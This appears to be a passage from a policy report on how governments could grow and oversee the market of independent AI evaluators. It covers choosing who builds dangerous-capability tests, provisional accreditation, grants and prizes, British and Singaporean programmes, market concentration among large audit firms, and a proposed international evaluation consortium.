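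| A government institute builds the test | It is independent and can use classified information | It is expensive, and outside evaluators gain no experience |
| Government and contractors build it together | Officials get outside expertise and can watch the work | It is expensive and takes time to coordinate |
| Outside evaluators build it with a grant | More evaluators enter the field and try more methods | The funder knows less about the quality of the work |
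| The developer builds it | It has the expertise and the model, and the cost is low | It gains from a test that finds little |

The paper's abstract mentions nine criteria for choosing a route, but the section that explains them lists eight. The first step in choosing is to identify who can build the test, which depends on knowledge of the risk, skill in the method, security clearance, access to the model and money. The second is to pick the most suitable of these candidates, based on how urgent the test is and whether the candidate has good reason to prevent the harm. If the candidate has a conflict of interest, it also matters whether officials could tell if the test didn't work.

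One of the paper's examples is a test of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon by explaining information that is already public. The suggested method is an uplift study, which measures how much better people do at a related task with the model's help. Here is how four candidates might fare:

| Candidate | Able to build it? | Suitable? |
|---|---|---|
| Government institute | Yes, if it can hire or borrow biologists | Independent, but hiring could take months |
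| Non-profit specialising in biological risks | Yes | Quick, and independent if developers don't fund it |
| AI developer | Yes | Quick, but only if officials can verify the test |
| Accounting firm | No, it has no biologists | |

Thurnherr and colleagues conclude that governments should fund several outside evaluators to build such tests, and possibly require developers to build some that officials can verify. They would instead have a government institute build any test for detailed instructions for an advanced weapon, because that work might require classified information and deep access to the model.

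The scheme is useful mainly because it keeps governments from doing everything themselves. It doesn't settle what to do when the criteria conflict, and its authors say it isn't detailed enough to guide every decision. If a developer could build a test in two months and a non-profit would need six, a government worried about an imminent danger could use the developer's test at first and pay the non-profit to build a replacement. The 15 authors include staff of Apollo Research, SecureBio and the UK AI Security Institute, all of which could gain work from the scheme.

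The paper also assumes that an uplift study is fairly cheap. Designing one may be cheap, but the earlier hacking example needed more than 400 people in each group for a clear answer. Paying 800 volunteers £300 each would cost £240,000, excluding researchers' pay.

### Letting newcomers prove themselves

A new evaluator can't show a record of good work until somebody lets it work. **Provisional accreditation** would let it do a few jobs under close supervision before it seeks full accreditation.

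In the earlier example of 100 firms, 24 competent firms and 3 incompetent ones passed a strict entry test, and 16 competent firms failed it. If every firm that passed the strict test would also pass the lenient one, another 12 competent firms and 15 incompetent ones would get in under the lenient test. A supervisor could accredit those 27 provisionally, for one job each, and re-test half of each firm's findings. If an incompetent firm's report has four false findings out of 40, re-testing 20 gives a 95% chance of catching at least one, so about 14 of the 15 would fail. Clients could then choose among 36 competent firms, 12 more than with the strict test alone, and about four incompetent ones. Their chance of picking a competent firm at random would be 90%, about the same as with the strict test alone.

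Under this arrangement, some of the first clients would get bad reports, so provisional evaluators should start with models that are far below any danger threshold. The supervisor would also have to investigate each disagreement before failing an evaluator, since honest evaluators sometimes get different results. Re-testing half of a basic AAL-1 audit might cost $150,000 to $300,000. A levy on developers should pay for the re-testing, because new evaluators couldn't afford it.

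Accreditation doesn't get a newcomer access to a model. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that government institutes negotiate access for outside evaluators, which would help those too small to bargain with a developer. They also suggest that governments temporarily take on some of the evaluators' legal liability, since uncertainty about liability can lead small evaluators to accept exploitative contracts. Both ideas seem sensible for the first few years, though a government that pays for evaluators' mistakes should also be able to check their work.

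A **research exemption** would free evaluators from entry rules when no law relies on their work. It should depend on how people use the results, not on who did the work. A university group or a two-person start-up could then publish a new test without registering, but a developer couldn't use the results to satisfy an audit requirement. Developers might still advertise a favourable exempt study as an audit, so the law could require such studies to state on the first page that they are not audits, and treat a developer's claim that one is an audit as a false statement. The exemption would work alongside safe harbours.

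A **sandbox** is a trial in which a regulator relaxes certain rules under supervision. In DSIT's *AI Growth Lab* (2025), the British government asked for evidence on a proposed sandbox for AI products and services that existing regulation holds back. Evaluators could use a sandbox too. Under the federal FRONTIER bill, an IVO that replaces an approved test risks its licence. In a sandbox, it could run a new test alongside the approved one for six months, and the supervisor would ignore the new test's failures when judging the IVO's work. The IVO should still have to report any danger the new test found.

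### Paying for new methods

The UK government says the market gives firms little incentive to invest in new assurance methods. This is plausible, because if a firm spends a year inventing a better test, its rivals may copy it as soon as the firm publishes the details.

Prizes suit problems with checkable answers. A supervisor could plant hidden faults in several models and pay $1 million to the team that finds the most. If ten equally good teams enter and each spends $80,000, entering is profitable on average, because each team has a one-in-ten chance of winning. But nine teams would each lose $80,000, which could put a small one out of business. Paying each team $50,000 at the start and the winner another $500,000 would cost the supervisor the same and cut each losing team's loss to $30,000.

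**Grants** are better for work whose outcome nobody can predict. Soder and Oueslati recommend both grants and competitions to build up the supply of evaluators in Europe. Britain has several schemes:

- The Fairness Innovation Challenge gave four teams a total of more than £500,000 to develop ways of auditing AI for bias in healthcare, hiring, finance and higher education. It ended in March 2025, and the results are public.
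- The AI Security Institute's first grant fund offers researchers anywhere in the world up to £200,000 each, according to the UK Government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*. That wouldn't pay the volunteers in the uplift study above.
- UKRI's *Frontier AI Benchmarking Datasets* offers a share of up to £4.5 million for data and benchmarks. Only groups of organisations can apply, and at least one member claiming money must be a small or medium-sized business.

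UKRI's condition guarantees small firms some of the money. But a five-person team may have to spend weeks finding partners and agreeing who owns the results, and a larger partner may choose the method.

Government contracts can help a new firm more than grants, because they give it a customer it can name to others. In August 2026 Britain opened the first four competitions in a £100 million scheme to buy and test British AI for public services. One is for security testing of AI agents (Salvador, 2026, *UK opens first challenges under £100 million AI procurement scheme*). The other three are unrelated to evaluation, so evaluators will probably get only a fraction of the £100 million.

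**Shared tools** save new evaluators from each having to build their own. The UK AI Security Institute publishes Inspect, free software for running tests on language models. It has also worked with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined on secure enclaves, protected computing environments in which outsiders can test a model without either side revealing its secrets. If a basic testing platform costs $500,000 to build, 20 evaluators working separately would spend $10 million. But if they all shared one platform, a bug in it could spoil everyone's results in the same way. Funding two would cost $1 million and let evaluators compare them.

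**Public institutes** can also invent methods and share them with other evaluators. Thurnherr and colleagues warn that an institute that does everything itself could become a single point of failure if its budget fell. An institute avoids this only if others learn to use its methods, so it should publish them with working examples and train outside evaluators to run them.

### What Britain's fund and Singapore's pilot have done

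In September 2025 the UK government announced an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund and promised to open it for applications in spring 2026. OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026) describes it as supporting research, pilot projects, prototypes and new methods.

Most of the money seems to have gone to one public laboratory. In January 2026 the government gave the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute, a four-year contract to set up a Centre for AI Measurement. DSIT's contract notice, *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026), gives the value as £10.5 million before tax. The government awarded the contract without competition, saying that technical reasons left no reasonable alternative. NPL calls the Centre a cornerstone of the fund. If the contract comes out of the £11 million, it takes up about 95% and leaves £500,000 for everyone else, roughly what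 the Fairness Innovation Challenge gave to four teams.

The Centre is still at an early stage. In September it asked evaluators, developers, buyers and regulators which testing problems it should tackle first (Crick, 2026, *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK*). Later that month, the agenda in techUK's *One year on* (2026) still included what the fund should prioritise "as it opens for applications". The Centre scheduled its official launch for 10 November and promised to tell guests about "future funding and support opportunities" (NPL, *Centre for AI Measurement official launch*).

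A measurement institute is a reasonable choice for this work because evaluators badly need better ways to estimate the uncertainty in their results. The Centre is also supposed to help start-ups develop and test new tools. But its contract requires only three research outputs a year, which it could produce without any evaluator using them. A better target would be the number of outside evaluators that had used one of the Centre's methods for a paying client.

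In February 2025 Singapore's AI Verify Foundation and its parent agency, IMDA, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which paired specialist testing firms with companies already using generative AI. One aim was to expand the market for third-party testing, according to MDDI's *Singapore Announces New AI Safety Initiatives at the Global AI Action Summit*. IMDA reports that 16 testers worked with 17 companies. By the end of May the foundation had published a report and 17 case studies.

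The pilot's main benefit for a new tester was a client with a real system, which is hard to get without a reputation. The pilot found that human experts were essential at every stage, from designing tests to interpreting the results, according to EDB's *Initiative by IMDA, AI Verify Foundation tests AI accuracy, trustworthiness*. AI has improved a lot since then, so the finding may be partly out of date. But the AI agents that helped investigate the Hugging Face hack in summer 2026 were still often unreliable. Automation will probably let each specialist do more, but it won't end the shortage soon.

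The pilot contributed to IMDA's starter kit for testing AI applications. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?*, the first version covered four risks: hallucination, undesirable content, data leaks and attacks on the system. The foundation planned to keep matching testers with companies, for example through an "assurance clinic", and had already recruited the first members of the next group. By October 2026 the foundation was using the starter kit to help judge firms for accreditation.

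Going from experiments to guidelines to accreditation in 20 months is fast, and trying the tests first probably made the guidelines more realistic. But this order disadvantages latecomers, who must meet guidelines that the firms in the pilot helped to shape. The pilot also dealt with companies' applications, so it provides little evidence about how to bring new evaluators into work on frontier models.

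### If a few large firms do most of the work

Entry rules could leave AI audits to a few accounting and certification firms. These firms already have lawyers, insurance, secure offices and procedures for keeping records. Britain's chartered accountants also have a code of ethics. Their professional body, ICAEW, thinks the UK roadmap's concern with independence and competence matches that code (*Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models*). Such a firm could pass an accreditation test based on conduct and paperwork at very little cost.

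Established organisations often help write the rules too. The founding members of the British consortium preparing an AI assurance profession include the certifier BSI and its accreditor, UKAS. None of the members is a small evaluation firm. The consortium has an industry advisory group, and paying a few small evaluators to sit on it would cost little.

A concentrated market would make it harder for developers to find an independent auditor. Suppose there are four large firms, and each sells other services to 70% of developers. If those ties are statistically independent, 24% of developers would have ties to all four firms and no independent auditor to hire. Adding two small evaluators that each have ties to 20% of developers would reduce that share to about 1%.

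Methods would suffer as well. A large firm wants a procedure that hundreds of employees can follow in the same way. That uniformity is useful for checking records but discourages experiments. If the four firms relied on similar tests, they could all miss the same danger.

There is a serious case for having a few strong firms. A supervisor can inspect four firms thoroughly every year, and a large firm has the money to pay a fine or survive losing a client. Large firms may also do better work, since the PCAOB has found deficiencies less often at the Big Four than at other firms. But those inspections covered audits of company accounts, where decades of experience matter more than new ideas. Large firms are also harder to punish. If one of four equal firms lost its licence, each of the others would have to take on 33% more work, compared with 11% if there were ten equal firms.

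To keep large firms from taking the whole market, a system could have them lead compliance audits, which they do well, but reserve at least 20% of each audit's budget for an unrelated specialist to test the model. Ten audits a year at $1 million each would provide specialists with at least $2 million, enough to support two evaluators with annual budgets of $1 million each. A neutral body should assign the specialist, because a specialist that depended on a large firm for work might hesitate to contradict it.

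Singapore's experience suggests that accreditation doesn't have to favour large firms. Only one of its first five accredited testers, PwC Singapore, belongs to a Big Four network. Free accreditation for narrow tasks probably helps.

### An international consortium

Another proposal would divide the work among evaluators in several countries. In *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI*, Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues (2023) propose a body of AI developers and third-party evaluators that would coordinate evaluations and produce standards. They thought there were too few kinds of evaluator, and that the existing ones were not independent enough and divided their efforts badly.

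Their list of known third-party evaluators in September 2023 shows the problem. Of the six organisations, three were studying deception or closely related behaviour and only one biological risks. None was examining broader effects on society, such as risks to financial stability. The list wasn't exhaustive, but the pattern partly persists, since OpenAI's four assessors in 2026 are mostly looking at alignment and safeguards.

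A consortium could also save small evaluators a lot of negotiating. If six evaluators, five developers and four regulators each deal directly with every organization in the other two groups, there are 74 relationships. If they all go through a consortium, there are 15. An evaluator with five staff could then sign one confidentiality agreement and pass one security check, instead of doing both for each of the five developers.

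The main weakness is that developers would be members, and could steer the consortium towards risks on which their models do well or keep out an evaluator they disliked. Two narrower bodies already exist: the AI Evaluator Forum for evaluators and an international network for government institutes. Letting these two bodies share out the work, with developers allowed to comment but not vote, would probably be safer. The two bodies could begin with the risks that nobody is testing, and offer some of those jobs first to evaluators with fewer than 20 staff.
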